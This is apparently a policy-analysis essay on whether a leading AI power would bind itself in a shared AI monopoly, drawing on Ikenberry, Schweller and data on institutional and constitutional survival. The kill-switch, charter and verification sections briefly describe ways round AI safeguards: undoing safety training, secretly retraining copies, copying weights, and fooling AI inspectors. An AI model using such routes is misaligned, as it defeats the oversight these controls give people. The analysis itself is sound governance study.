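Schweller proposed a test to settle his argument with Jervis. If institutions slowly change what states want, states should depart from the rules less often over time, even as the leading state loses relative power. If states follow the rules less and less while the leader is clearly in decline, the long-run effects Jervis describes are weak or illusory.

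American behaviour before 2026 shows no steady trend in either direction. In August 1971, with its economic lead shrinking, the United States stopped exchanging dollars for gold, breaking one of its main postwar promises. That supports Schweller. But in 1995 it joined the World Trade Organization, where a country that loses a case cannot block the ruling by itself, as it could under the old trade agreement. That was a tighter limit than the United States had accepted at the height of its power. By 2019, however, the United States had disabled the organization's appeals body.

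The evidence from 2026 is more one-sided. *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), a memorandum President Trump signed on 7 January, ordered the government to leave 66 organizations. Thirty-one of them are UN bodies, for which withdrawal means ending American participation or funding as far as the law allows. The White House said in *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026) that the organizations no longer served American interests.

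The list includes the UN climate treaty, the scientific panel that assesses climate change, the UN Register of Conventional Arms, the International Law Commission, and minor bodies such as the International Cotton Advisory Committee. It omits NATO, the IMF, the World Bank and the World Trade Organization, the institutions most important to Ikenberry's argument, although the memorandum says the review is continuing. The United States has a veto over major decisions in two of the institutions it has kept, the IMF and the Security Council. Schweller would expect a strong state to keep the institutions it can control and leave others.

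The withdrawals continued during the year. In September the United States left a European anti-corruption body it had taken part in since 2000. Lee (2026), in *US withdraws from European anti-corruption panel in latest shift*, reported that only Russia and Belarus had left before it. In November the United States sent no delegation to the annual UN climate summit for the second year in a row, according to Gelles and Friedman (2026), in *The U.S. Quit Global Climate Talks*. It still gives the UN some support. Dragu (2026), in *U.S. Keeps UN Afloat With $725 Million Payment*, relays a Reuters report that the administration told Congress in August that it would pay the UN $725 million.

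This clearly departs from the rules, but Schweller's test also requires that the United States be in decline, which is less clear. By common estimates, it produced nearly half of the world's output just after the war and produces about a quarter today. Most of that fall had happened by 1980. China has come much closer to matching it since then, but the United States still has the strongest armed forces and leads in AI. Kagan (2026), in *America vs. the World*, argues that the American order ended because the United States no longer wanted to sustain it, even though it still had the material means to do so.

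If Kagan is right, the test cannot clearly support Schweller, because its condition has not been met. But this does little to help Ikenberry. Realists can explain why a weakening leader loses control of its institutions. It is harder for anyone to explain why a strong leader would give up institutions it designed to serve its own interests, and hardest for Ikenberry, whose theory implies that leaving should be very difficult after eighty years of membership.

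Other states' behaviour fits Jervis better. Gelles and Friedman reported that 197 nations would be represented at the climate summit that the United States skipped. Schweller expects institutions to bind weaker states as long as a powerful leader enforces the rules. The United States has stopped enforcing the climate rules, yet nearly every other state still attends, perhaps from habit or because each wants a say. But attending requires little of them, so it is weak evidence that they will cut their emissions.

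Jervis's mechanisms may also have worked in reverse inside the United States. Open trade created supporters among exporters, but it also hurt workers whose factories closed, and some of them came to support politicians who opposed the whole system. *After Victory* says little about the opponents an institution can create.

### Ikenberry's later views

Ikenberry has adjusted his position as American policy has changed. In 2017 he wrote that the orders built by great powers "have usually ended in murder, not suicide", and that the United States had begun to sabotage its own order. His *Reflections on After Victory* (2019) examined the theory in light of the Iraq War, the rise of China and Trump's "radical assault" on the postwar order. He also conceded that his early claims about continuity after the Cold War had been too strong.

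In February 2026 Ikenberry told Maben (2026), in *John Ikenberry on whether the Liberal International Order can Survive Trump 2.0*, that the liberal international order had become more likely to collapse because the Trump administration was deliberately trying to dismantle it. He still considered its institutions "very hard to kill". A president could weaken NATO but would need an act of Congress to leave it. Other organizations would continue with less money or more Chinese influence, and a later American government could return to them. Countries such as Canada, Japan and South Korea had their own reasons to keep them going.

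Others disagree about how much of the American-led order will survive. *Can the Liberal Order Survive America's Retreat?* (2026) predicts a patchwork of regional orders around weakened global institutions. Foreign Affairs' *Don't Give Up on Global Order* (2026) disputes that the order is dead and warns that believing so could make it come true. Nye (2025) thought it might be impossible to tell before 2029 whether the change was lasting or part of a cycle.

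*After Victory* argues that weaker states fear being abandoned or dominated by the leading state, and the United States is now doing some of both. Leaving the climate talks is a form of abandonment. Walt (2026) describes a policy closer to domination in *The Predatory Hegemon*, and in an interview with Hedges of the same title, he explains that Trump uses American leverage to extract concessions from close allies as well as adversaries. Ikenberry identified both dangers correctly but was too confident that institutions among democracies would prevent them.

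Ikenberry's defence is that the institutions can outlive American membership. The climate talks, for example, can continue without the United States because the other members still have a reason to meet. This defence would not help an AI monopoly, because a single capable defector would end it.

The founders could make it harder for the United States to leave by requiring the consent of Congress, as with NATO. Ikenberry wants Congress to limit what presidents can do to international commitments by executive order. But he cites evidence that polarised countries find it harder to make lasting commitments, because the next government may reject what the last one signed. The United States left UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, in 1984, rejoined in 2003, left again in 2018, rejoined in 2023 and announced in 2025 that it would leave again. An ally that closed its own frontier laboratories to join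 an American-led monopoly could not rebuild them each time a new president took office.

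## Whether a leader whose advantage keeps growing would bind itself

In Ikenberry's account, victors accept limits because they expect their power to decline, so a country that expects its power to grow has less reason to bind itself. Ikenberry (2005) wrote in *Power and liberal order* that the United States would have a reason to reduce its commitments only if its officials thought its dominance would "last forever".

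An AI leader might come close to believing that if its own AI kept widening its lead.

### What a lasting lead is worth

A simple calculation with illustrative numbers shows how much depends on this belief. Suppose a country that dominates the others gains 1 unit of benefit a year while its lead lasts. The lead survives each year with probability q, and once it ends the country gets nothing. If the country binds itself instead, it gets a smaller share, s, every year forever.

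The country cares less about later benefits than about present ones. Its discount factor, d, is what a unit of benefit next year is worth to it today. Domination is then worth 1 + dq + (dq)² and so on, which adds up to 1/(1 − dq). Binding is worth s + ds + d²s and so on, or s/(1 − d). Binding is better when

s > (1 − d)/(1 − dq)

The table uses a discount factor of 0.95.

| Yearly chance that the lead survives (q) | Average length of the lead | Share above which binding is better | The same, if enforcing domination costs 0.3 a year |
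|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 years | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| 0.99 | 100 years | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| 1 | Permanent | 1 | 0.70 |

A country that expects to lead for about ten years gains from binding itself even if it keeps little more than a third of what it could take. If it expects to lead for a century, it must keep 84 percent to gain from binding itself, and other states might see little difference between that and domination. So a lead does not have to last forever, as Ikenberry suggested, to remove most of the reason for restraint.

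A dominant leader also has to spend part of its gains on watching the other states and putting down resistance. If it spends 0.3 a year, domination yields only 0.7, and every figure falls by 30 percent. Even a permanent leader would then bind itself in return for more than 70 percent. But AI could make enforcement much cheaper by replacing soldiers and police, and the countries with the most lasting leads would probably have the lowest enforcement costs.

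The calculation assumes that the rules last for ever, which favours binding. If they survive each year with probability r, the required share becomes (1 − dr)/(1 − dq). With q at 0.90, lowering r from 1 to 0.97 raises the share from 0.34 to 0.54. If the rules are no more durable than the lead, the share is at least 1, and the leader gains nothing by binding itself.

A leading country whose AI systems did most of its work might also want very little from other countries. Ikenberry notes that after 1945 the United States accepted more limits in Europe than in East Asia, partly because it wanted more from the Europeans.

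### Promises made before the lead

Even a leader that wanted to share power might fail to convince anyone that it would, because once it had a decisive lead, nobody could punish it for breaking its promise. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies James Fearon's 1995 argument about this problem to superintelligence. Two rational states should prefer a negotiated settlement to a costly war, but a state that is falling behind may fight anyway, because it cannot trust its rival to honour the settlement later.

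*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could assure its rivals that it would not use AI to threaten their survival. It identifies two difficulties. AI could make the country so rich and powerful that penalties which look severe today would become trivial. The country's intentions could also change, either because new people took office or because the same people gained power that nobody had held before.

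Spending a fortune to show good intentions would do little to reassure a rival, because a government that secretly planned to dominate would be at least as willing to spend the money. It would have more to gain from avoiding an attack in the meantime. In Patell and Guest's basic model, a public promise reassures a rival only if breaking it would hurt an aggressive leader at least as much as domination would benefit it. Damage to the leader's reputation would rarely be that severe. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China, and foreign governments could do little to a country that no longer needed them.

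*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues, more pessimistically, that no realistic commitment can change what states stand to gain or lose when their survival is at stake. If that is right, a leader's promise is worth little unless other states can physically stop the leader from breaking it, or the leader's own AI systems refuse to help it do so.

### Kill switches, divided weights and chips held abroad

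Forethought would give nine governments access to kill switches and divide the encrypted model weights among them. No group of states has such an arrangement in 2026. The American kill switch bills would give the power only to the American government. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a House bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. In September the Senate blocked a request for unanimous consent to advance a different bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). The House bill's sponsor, Ted Lieu, still hoped in late November to pass shutdown powers before the session ended, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill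 Switch Bill* (2026).

A leader could escape a shared switch by disabling it, by copying the weights before anyone used the switch, or by training another model in a data centre without one. Dividing the weights among the members protects the others only until the members agree to combine the pieces. The host's chips have to decrypt the model to run it, and the host could then keep a copy unless the hardware prevented this.

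Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If it attacked another state, the host could seize or destroy the chips. To avoid that loss, the United States would have to strike its victim and the host at the same time. But the threat would matter only if the chips abroad were a large share of its total, and a leader with a fast-growing economy might soon replace any it lost.

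The punishment could also be automatic. Patell and Guest imagine a switch that cuts the power to important military data centres if sensors detect an American first strike. They compare it to the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which UN sanctions would return after a complaint of serious non-compliance unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. The sanctions returned in September 2025, but Russia and China refused to recognise them. The power switch would not need anyone's cooperation, but an enemy could try to trigger it with false evidence of an attack.

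### Control of the chip supply

Countries that supply the leader's chips already have some power over it. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of those chips. If deliveries stopped, an American project would struggle to expand.

But this power shrinks as the project grows. Chips keep working for years after delivery, so the leader could stockpile them while it built its own factories. It could also use AI to get more out of each chip. So suppliers would have to use their power early, before they could be sure the leader intended to dominate them.

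The chip controls that Congress is considering would mostly help the United States watch other countries. The Chip Security Act would require ways to check that exported chips have not reached forbidden destinations. In mid-November 2026 it was one of three chip-security bills the Senate might add to the annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The American chip industry association had called the requirements "potentially infeasible", but a congressman said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet them.

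*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that the bill makes inspections optional and does not require them to be random, so a smuggler could move chips before the inspectors came. The passage Rehman quotes applies to chips that companies export or transfer within foreign countries, so inspections under it would give China or the Netherlands no information about data centres in Texas.

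### AI systems that obey a joint charter

AI companies already write documents that describe how their models should behave, and train the models to follow them. The members of an AI monopoly could write such a document together. Forethought wants it to prevent the AI from being loyal to any one country or person. Patell and Guest discuss models that would respect other states' sovereignty, as the UN Charter requires. If this worked, a leader's own AI systems would refuse to help it disarm its rivals.

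As of 2026, developers cannot make such refusals reliable. Users still get models to do things that their developers tried to prevent, and someone with the weights can cheaply undo much of the training. A leader could therefore retrain a copy in secret. It could also do ordinary research with a model that obeyed the charter, then use the results to build weapons that needed no AI.

A leader could also escape the restriction by having its AI help design a successor without it. To prevent this, developers might train each model to refuse to work on any successor that lacked the restriction. Patell and Guest warn that such training would make mistakes in a model's goals harder to correct, and that someone could use the same method to make bad principles permanent.

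*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that an AI system's commitment may be credible only if no human can override it, so governments that want to be believed would have a reason to give up control of it. A government could also use such a system to make its threats more believable.

### Verification of treaties by AI

These safeguards would reassure other states only if those states could confirm that the leader's known AI systems obeyed the rules and that it had no secret ones. An AI inspector could help by reading a laboratory's records and reporting only whether the laboratory had complied, which would protect its secrets. But the leader would have the best AI, so it might be able to fool an inspector built by its rivals, and they would have little reason to trust one built by the leader.

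Any inspector also needs records that the leader cannot fake. Ammann and Dalrymple, in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, describe software that could prove claims about AI mathematically without revealing the underlying data, but they call it "egregiously expensive" for this purpose and favour building verification into the hardware. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, examine how chips that enforce agreed rules could limit dangerous uses of AI and help preserve a balance of power. In February 2026 Patell and Guest noted that this technology might still need several years of development. Even then, a leader could train models on older chips or make unrestricted ones in a secret factory.

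### Whether principle or doubt would be enough

Even without these mechanisms, a leader might bind itself because it thought domination was wrong. Ikenberry argues that the United States has a tradition of seeing law as the source of legitimate government, and that Americans would prefer "a world of rules" to ruling the world. The American withdrawals of 2026 make that tradition look less dependable. Still, AI might create so much wealth that even half of it would give a country nearly everything it wanted. A fairly weak moral objection to domination could then outweigh the value of the other half. This argument would not persuade leaders who wanted power over others for its own sake.

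Doubt about whether its lead will last could also be enough to make a country bind itself. If it thinks the lead is equally likely to be permanent or to have a 10 percent chance of ending each year, the share it needs in the calculation above falls from 1 to 0.67.

There are good reasons for such doubt. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that it is easy to overstate the military advantage of having AGI first, because opponents adapt and a decisive victory over a great power is hard even for a perfect intelligence. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* adds that the size of the gap matters more than who is first. A one-week lead would not make the United States supreme if Chinese AI stayed nearly as good.

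A leader can also demonstrate restraint more easily when its rivals are uncertain. According to Patell and Guest, a rival that is unsure whether a decisive lead is possible, or whether the United States would abuse one, may need only modest reassurance to decide against a preventive war. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race could create so much uncertainty about the balance of power that fear of being overtaken leads to war. Uncertainty therefore helps most when states treat it as a reason to negotiate.

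### Binding before or after the outcome is known

A country should accept worse terms before it knows whether it will win. Suppose the United States has a 60 percent chance of gaining a permanent lead, China has the other 40 percent, and the loser gets nothing. Beforehand, the United States should accept any share above 60 percent and China any share above 40 percent. If the race also has a one in ten chance of ending in a disaster that leaves both with nothing, these figures fall to 54 and 36 percent, which leaves 10 percent of the total to bargain over. Once the United States has won, it has no self-interested reason to accept less than everything, except to avoid the burden of enforcement.

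Overconfidence could prevent an early deal. If the United States put its chances at 70 percent and China put its own at 50, they would want shares of at least 0.63 and 0.45, which add up to more than the whole. Secrecy about unreleased models makes such misjudgements more likely. However, talks are at least possible. CNAS (2026), an American research institute, reported in August that the prospects for AI diplomacy had improved since the American and Chinese leaders discussed the subject in Beijing in May.

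Binding early also lets other states install switches and inspectors while the leader is still too weak to remove them. These controls might not have to be permanent because, as Patell and Guest point out, rivals who expect to catch up need protection only until they do.

One advantage of binding after victory is that the leader's offer to share power is more likely to be sincere. A country that plans to dominate has every reason to hide its plans before victory, but no need to hide them afterwards. The leader could still withdraw the offer whenever it liked, unless it gave other states enough chips and model weights to resist it.

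The case for binding early is stronger, but much of the technology it requires is not ready. Chips that enforce an agreement may be years away, and the American lead could become decisive before they arrive. Founders who wanted to start sooner would have to rely on cruder measures, such as putting a large part of the computing power in other countries and keeping the leader dependent on foreign chipmaking machines.

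## Whether negotiated orders outlast imposed ones

A leader that binds itself gives up some power in return for rules it hopes will last. The bargain is worth much less if negotiated rules fail as often as imposed ones. Young expected imposed orders to collapse when power shifts, and Ikenberry expected negotiated ones to outlive their founder's dominance. Since the early 2000s, political scientists have collected data on hundreds of international organizations, constitutions and peace settlements. The data allow a rough test of both predictions.

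The evidence conflicts. Constitutions written with wide participation tend to last, and those written under foreign occupation tend not to. But after a war, terms dictated by the winner often keep the peace longer than negotiated terms. Studies of international organizations are less directly relevant because they measure an organization's structure and membership, not how freely its founders agreed.

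### How international organizations die

*Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) examines 561 organizations that governments created between 1815 and 2005, each with at least three member states, a permanent office and regular meetings. By 2015, 218 of them (39 percent) had ceased to exist, although scholars had long assumed that international organizations almost never die. Those 218 had lasted 23 years on average, and about half had ended within 20 years.

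Organizations die more often around upheavals. In the 1940s, 29 percent of existing organizations died, compared with 5 percent in the 1980s and 18 percent in the 1990s, after the Cold War. This fits Young's view that shifts in power destroy regimes, but members had freely negotiated many of the organizations that died.

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni then used survival analysis, which estimates how each feature of an organization changes its risk of dying at a given age. Organizations with more members had a lower risk, as did those with technical or scientific tasks. Security organizations were more likely than economic ones to end without a successor. The First World War provided a separate check. Of the 47 organizations that existed in 1914, 16 died during the war or in the decade after it. The survivors averaged 14 members, while those that died averaged seven. Four of the 24 organizations open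 to every state died, compared with 12 of the 23 with restricted membership.

These results are weaker evidence for general consent than they seem. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni used the last recorded number of members, so some organizations may have many members because they lasted, rather than the other way round. The finding on open membership is also shaky. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni describes open organizations as safer, but in the article's main statistical model, restricted membership is associated with a lower risk of death once region and size are held constant. A large membership also does not show that many states took part in the founding. A few governments wrote the original terms of both Intelsat and the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

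Debre and Dijkstra (2020), in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, examined a sample of 150 organizations from 1815 to 2014. Thirty-six had died, 16 had given way to a replacement and nine had joined another organization. Staff size was the only clear predictor of death. In the main estimate for the period after 1945, an organization with more than 50 employees had about one ninth of the risk of a smaller one. Only four large organizations died, among them the League of Nations and COMECON, the Soviet bloc's economic organization.

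Part of this effect may come from gaps in the records. Debre and Dijkstra had exact staff numbers for only 100 organizations, and most of those with missing numbers had failed. They counted an organization as small if they found no sign of a large staff, so some failed organizations may look small only because few records of them survive. Governments also hire more people for organizations they already value. An AI monopoly would almost certainly employ more than 50 people however it began, so the finding doesn't suggest that one founding route is more durable than another.

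The study also found that the distribution of power among members had no measurable effect on survival, which bears more closely on the founding route. Organizations with one dominant member did not die noticeably sooner than others. With only 36 deaths in the sample, the study could have missed a moderate effect, but it gives no support to the idea that an unequal order is bound to be fragile.

Organizations that allowed majority votes were at high risk of dying in their early years, but after about a decade they became safer than those that required consensus. Of the 60 with majority voting, 12 died, at an average age of 15. Debre and Dijkstra suggest that stable voting coalitions take time to form. An AI monopoly might not have that time, since its members could most want to leave during its first decade.

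### When members leave

A monopoly founded by consent could fail if its members change their minds and leave. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024), in *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, followed 532 organizations from 1909 to 2014 and found that withdrawals in general did not raise the risk of death. The remaining members are often more united, because the one who left usually disagreed with them.

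A founding member's departure, by contrast, raised the risk of an organization's death in the following year about fivefold, perhaps because the organization lost leadership and legitimacy. This estimate rests on very few cases, since only about 7 percent of the 136 deaths in the data, or roughly ten, followed any withdrawal. Organizations were more likely to survive after an economically powerful member left. Some reformed in response, and some powerful members came back.

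More recent figures from the same researchers make the American withdrawals of 2026 look less drastic. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) counts 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year, and finds no recent increase. About half of the countries that leave eventually return, and by some calculations governments carry out only about 10 percent of their threats to leave. Of the 66 bodies the United States said it would leave, only a handful are among the roughly 90 formal intergovernmental organizations it belongs to. Most of the others are forums, funds and programmes, or parts of the UN.

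This is reassuring for ordinary organizations, which can wait for a member to come back, but less so for an AI monopoly that a single defector could end. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas also find that countries losing power relative to others are more likely to withdraw, since their bargaining position will only get worse. In a joint AI project, such a country could be one that contributed a strong national laboratory at the start and then lost influence.

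Exits can also spread. After Britain left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, eight other countries followed within five years. Fewer members would leave a forced monopoly this way while its founder could punish those who did. The low number of withdrawals would then reflect the founder's strength and would be weak evidence that members wanted to stay.

### How long constitutions last

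National constitutions offer a closer test of the founding routes, because some follow wide public consultation and others a military defeat. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007), in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, identified 792 constitutions that took effect in independent states between 1789 and 2006, of which only 192 were still in force. Their 2009 book on the same research, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, found that only half of constitutions last more than 19 years.

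In Elkins and colleagues' theory, the main threat to a constitution is a leader who wants more power than it allows. Such a leader can obey it anyway, change it legally, suspend it or replace it. Wars and other crises make it more tempting to break the rules. The leader is less likely to break them if many people know the constitution and will defend it, which is more likely when they helped to create it. An easy amendment procedure also helps, because the leader can then change one rule without discarding the rest. Consistent with this theory, they find that an inclusive adoption process, flexible amendment and detailed provisions all help constitutions endure. They estimate that design and process can add decades to a constitution's life.

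This result supports general consent more strongly than any other result on lifespan. It also supports charters that members can amend, although Debre and Dijkstra found no such benefit from flexible rules in international organizations. One possible reason is that governments can relieve pressure in an organization in other ways, such as ignoring a decision or paying their dues late.

The American constitution, the oldest national constitution still in force, is an exception. According to The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014), Ginsburg and Melton pointed out that a small group of men wrote it in defiance of their mandate, left out much detail and made it very hard to change. Its founding resembles the small-coalition route. The Articles of Confederation required all 13 states to approve any change, but the new constitution took effect among the states that ratified it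 once nine had done so. Rhode Island held out until May 1790, ratifying shortly after the Senate voted to cut off trade with it. A long lifespan can also conceal serious trouble, as the constitution remained legally in force through a civil war that killed more than 600,000 people.

Constitutions written under occupation are the closest thing to an imposed order in these data. In *Baghdad, Tokyo, Kabul*, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton found 42 constitutions adopted since 1816 during or shortly after a foreign occupation. Their life expectancy was about 13 years, compared with 17 for constitutions in general. Most ended before the occupation did or very soon after. Of the few that outlived it, half lasted no more than two more years.

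They attribute this to how constitutions are enforced. Courts enforce a contract, but a constitution survives only if each powerful group thinks it would do worse by trying to replace it, and if enough citizens resist when a leader breaks it. Under an occupation, foreign troops do the enforcing and local people get no practice at it. In Cuba, the constitution of 1902 gave the United States a right to intervene if democratic institutions failed. Cuban factions each tried to get the Americans to intervene on their side instead of compromising. The weaker members of an imposed AI monopoly might likewise take every dispute to the leader and never learn to settle disputes among themselves.

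Japan's constitution had the same kind of origin but a very different history. General Douglas MacArthur gave his staff a week in February 1946 to draft it, and Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2008) noted in *Military Occupations and their Constitutional Residue* that it was still formally unchanged 62 years later. Japanese officials won some concessions, including a second chamber of parliament and the removal of a clause under which all land ultimately belonged to the state. More importantly, each side of Japanese politics had something to protect. Conservatives had kept the emperor, and the left had gained Article 9, which renounces war. For decades the Socialists had enough seats to block the two-thirds majority needed for an amendment. An actor that imposed an AI monopoly could try to copy this by giving each major country a benefit that it would lose if the arrangement collapsed.

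The four-year gap in life expectancy is modest, and the comparison does not adjust for other differences. Occupied countries have often just lost a war, and their next constitution might have been short-lived whoever wrote it. The gap also depends partly on the occupier leaving, which the founder of an AI monopoly might never do.

### Peace after a war

Research on peace settlements began with a result that favours consent. In 2005 Suzanne Werner and Amy Yuen found that ceasefires in wars between states since the Second World War were significantly more likely to fail if they were reached under pressure from outsiders. Each side learns how strong the other is by fighting. If outsiders stop a war early, both sides may still think they could win, and the terms will not match what either expects to gain by fighting on.

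Two studies from 2008 reached nearly the opposite conclusion about terms set by the winner. Stephen Quackenbush and Jerome Venteicher found that in military disputes between states since 1816, imposed settlements led to longer peace than negotiated ones. Nigel Lo, Barry Hashimoto and Dan Reiter found that after wars between states from 1914 to 2001, peace lasted longer when the victor had replaced the loser's government, as the Allies did in Germany in 1945.

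The conflict is smaller than it seems, because these researchers mean different things by imposition and by success.

| Study | What was imposed | Measure of success | Did the imposed version last longer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elkins and colleagues | A constitution under foreign occupation | Years in force | No |
| Werner and Yuen | A ceasefire under outside pressure | No return to war | No |
| Quackenbush and Venteicher | Terms dictated by one side | No new military dispute | Yes |
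| Lo, Hashimoto and Reiter | A new government chosen by the victor | No return to war | Yes |

One explanation that fits all four results is that an order lasts while its terms match the balance of power and is in danger when they do not. A victor's terms match that balance on the day the war ends. Terms pressed on two undefeated armies may not match it at all, and an occupier's constitution stops matching it when the troops leave.

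If this is right, the danger for an AI monopoly depends on when its founders act. An actor with a decisive lead would resemble the victor, and its terms could last as long as the lead did. A treaty that other countries pushed on the United States and China after a serious accident would resemble Werner and Yuen's ceasefires. Each government might sign while privately believing it could still win the race, which would give it a reason to cheat. Negotiators could reduce this danger by giving each side better information about the other's unreleased models before signing.

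Later work weakens the case for imposition. In 2016 Alexander Downes and Lindsey O'Rourke examined open and covert attempts to change foreign governments and found that success seldom improved relations between the two countries. New leaders soon faced domestic pressures that pulled them away from their foreign sponsor. In his 2021 book *Catastrophic Success*, Downes found that imposed regime change also raised the risk of civil war, which a count of wars between states leaves out. Iraq has not fought another conventional war against the United States since 2003, but years of insurgency followed the invasion.

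### NATO and the Warsaw Pact

NATO and the Warsaw Pact are the best-known comparison between a mostly voluntary order and a mostly imposed one. Twelve countries founded NATO in 1949 under American leadership. The Soviet Union created the Warsaw Pact in 1955 with seven Eastern European states whose communist governments depended on Soviet support. Both alliances rested on treaties between formally equal states, and in both an officer from the leading power commanded the joint forces.

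NATO and the Warsaw Pact differed in what happened when a member defied the leader. In November 1956, Hungary announced that it was leaving the Warsaw Pact, and Soviet troops crushed its uprising and installed a new government. In 1966, President Charles de Gaulle withdrew French forces from NATO's military command and told allied troops to leave France. The allies moved their headquarters to Belgium, and France returned to the command in 2009. Albania left the Warsaw Pact in 1968, but it shared no border with any other member, which made it harder to invade.

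By 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev had made clear that Soviet troops would no longer rescue Eastern Europe's communist governments. Most of them fell within months, and the members dissolved the Warsaw Pact in July 1991. NATO had lost its main enemy, but none of its members left, and by 2024 it had grown from 16 members to 32. Debre and Dijkstra suggest that governments did not want to give up such an extensive institution when the future was uncertain. COMECON also had a large staff, but it too dissolved in 1991, so staff alone cannot explain the difference.

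The comparison fits Young's prediction that an imposed order falls when its leader can no longer sustain it, or no longer wants to. But the two alliances differed in many other ways. NATO's members were richer and mostly democratic. The Soviet economy was failing, and the Soviet Union itself broke up in December 1991, while the United States emerged stronger. NATO has therefore never had to survive the collapse of its leader. If the United States had broken up instead, NATO might have dissolved and the Warsaw Pact might have lasted.

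The Pact also lasted 36 years, well above the average of 23 for organizations that no longer exist and ten years longer than the League of Nations. Force can evidently hold an order together for a generation if the leader keeps using it. Members of a voluntary alliance can still face pressure. In 2018 President Trump threatened to leave NATO, and von Borzyskowski and Vabulas report that other members then sped up their planned increases in military spending.

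NATO is also better evidence for a small coalition than for general consent. Its founders agreed among themselves, left out their main rival and admitted others later. That helped it last, but the Soviet Union responded by forming its own alliance, as China might do in response to an AI coalition.

### Why the founding route is hard to isolate

Governments tend to negotiate where they already have interests in common and to impose an order where others resist. Negotiated organizations therefore start with easier problems, and would probably last longer even if the way they began made no difference. Many of the oldest ones, such as the Universal Postal Union, set technical standards that nearly every country wants. An AI monopoly would deal with power and security, where organizations more often cease to exist.

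In studies of peace, the same problem makes imposed settlements look more durable. A country that can dictate terms has usually beaten its opponent badly, and the opponent may keep the peace only because it has no army left. Researchers try to adjust for military strength, but they rarely find two similar wars with similar outcomes and different kinds of settlement.

An institution can also continue to exist formally after it has stopped working. When Germany withdrew from Europe's river commissions in November 1936, the commissions for the Elbe and the Oder stopped meeting for good, but Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2020) notes that nobody ever officially dissolved them. Most datasets count an organization as dead after ten years without a meeting. Under that rule, organizations that still meet but achieve nothing, which the political scientist Julia Gray calls zombies, count as alive. *Life, Death,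 Inertia, Change* (2020) argues for a broader scale that includes inertia.

An organization's death can be equally misleading, because another body may take over its work or assets. Of the 218 dead organizations in Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's study, 61 had successors that took over at least some of their work. *Governance abhors a vacuum* (Dijkstra et al., 2023) reports that legal arrangements or assets carried over to another body from 21 of the 26 defunct major organizations it examined. If the members of an AI monopoly dissolved it, its models and data centres would still exist, and a successor could use them to continue the monopoly under new rules.

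An organization can survive after its founders lose control of it. The great powers set up the European Commission of the Danube in 1856 to keep the river open to shipping, and it had its own ships, police and courts. After the First World War, the Commission was too useful to abolish, so the victors took it over and removed Germany, Austria, Russia and Turkey. An AI monopoly would be far more useful, and a shift in power might likewise change who ran it without ending it.

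None of the organizations in these studies controlled a technology that could defeat its own members. The Danube Commission's police could stop a barge but could not have stopped the German army. Imposed orders have tended to fail when enforcing them became too burdensome or the enforcer withdrew, and AI might remove both weaknesses. The historical record is therefore a better guide to an AI monopoly's first years, when it would still need its members' chips, money and territory, than to a later period when it could do without them.

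## Whether a monopoly must be accepted to last, and what earns acceptance

A monopoly that could do without its members' chips and money would still have to stop them from building frontier AI. Ian Hurd (1999), in *Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics*, gives three reasons why a state might obey a rule: coercion (it fears punishment), self-interest (it expects to gain by obeying) and legitimacy (it believes the rule ought to be obeyed). Hurd uses "legitimacy" only for what states believe, which is legitimacy in fact.

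Coercion and self-interest can look alike, since a threat and an offer both change what a state stands to gain. In Hurd's account, coercion leaves a state worse off than before, while self-interest leads it to the best option it has, even if someone else has removed better ones. An American threat to destroy a Brazilian data centre would be coercion. If the United States instead offered Brazil cheap access to American models in return for closing the data centre, Brazil could accept out of self-interest, even if an American export ban had already made the data centre almost useless.

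States that obey out of fear tend to cheat when nobody is watching, so the enforcer must spend heavily on surveillance. Punishment also causes resentment, which makes states less likely to obey without force next time. States that obey out of self-interest keep reconsidering and leave when they get a better offer. A state that believes in a rule obeys mostly out of habit and needs a special reason to break it. Hurd thinks this belief takes more resources to create than fear does but fewer to maintain.

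An AI monopoly that relied on self-interest would be in danger whenever someone found a cheaper way to train models. One that relied on fear would have to watch every large data centre constantly. Belief in its legitimacy would reduce both problems, but outsiders would struggle to measure that belief, because states behave the same whether they obey out of fear or conviction. Hurd suggests looking at the excuses states give when they break a rule, or at whether other powerful actors defend an institution under threat. Neither method is conclusive, and the second works only once the institution is in trouble.

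### Why rulers have needed willing helpers

A government cannot rule by fear alone, because the people who frighten everyone else must have some other reason to obey. David Hume wrote in 1741 that a Roman emperor might drive his subjects like animals, but he had to lead his guards "like men, by their opinion". The guards did not have to think the emperor was a rightful ruler, since good pay might be enough to secure their cooperation.

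Wolfgang Kapp needed officials and workers as well as soldiers to govern Germany. In March 1920 he and a group of army officers seized Berlin and declared a new government. The elected government fled, and its supporters called a general strike, which shut down much of the city. Many senior civil servants refused to carry out Kapp's orders, and the central bank refused to give him money. He gave up after four days, although his troops still held the capital.

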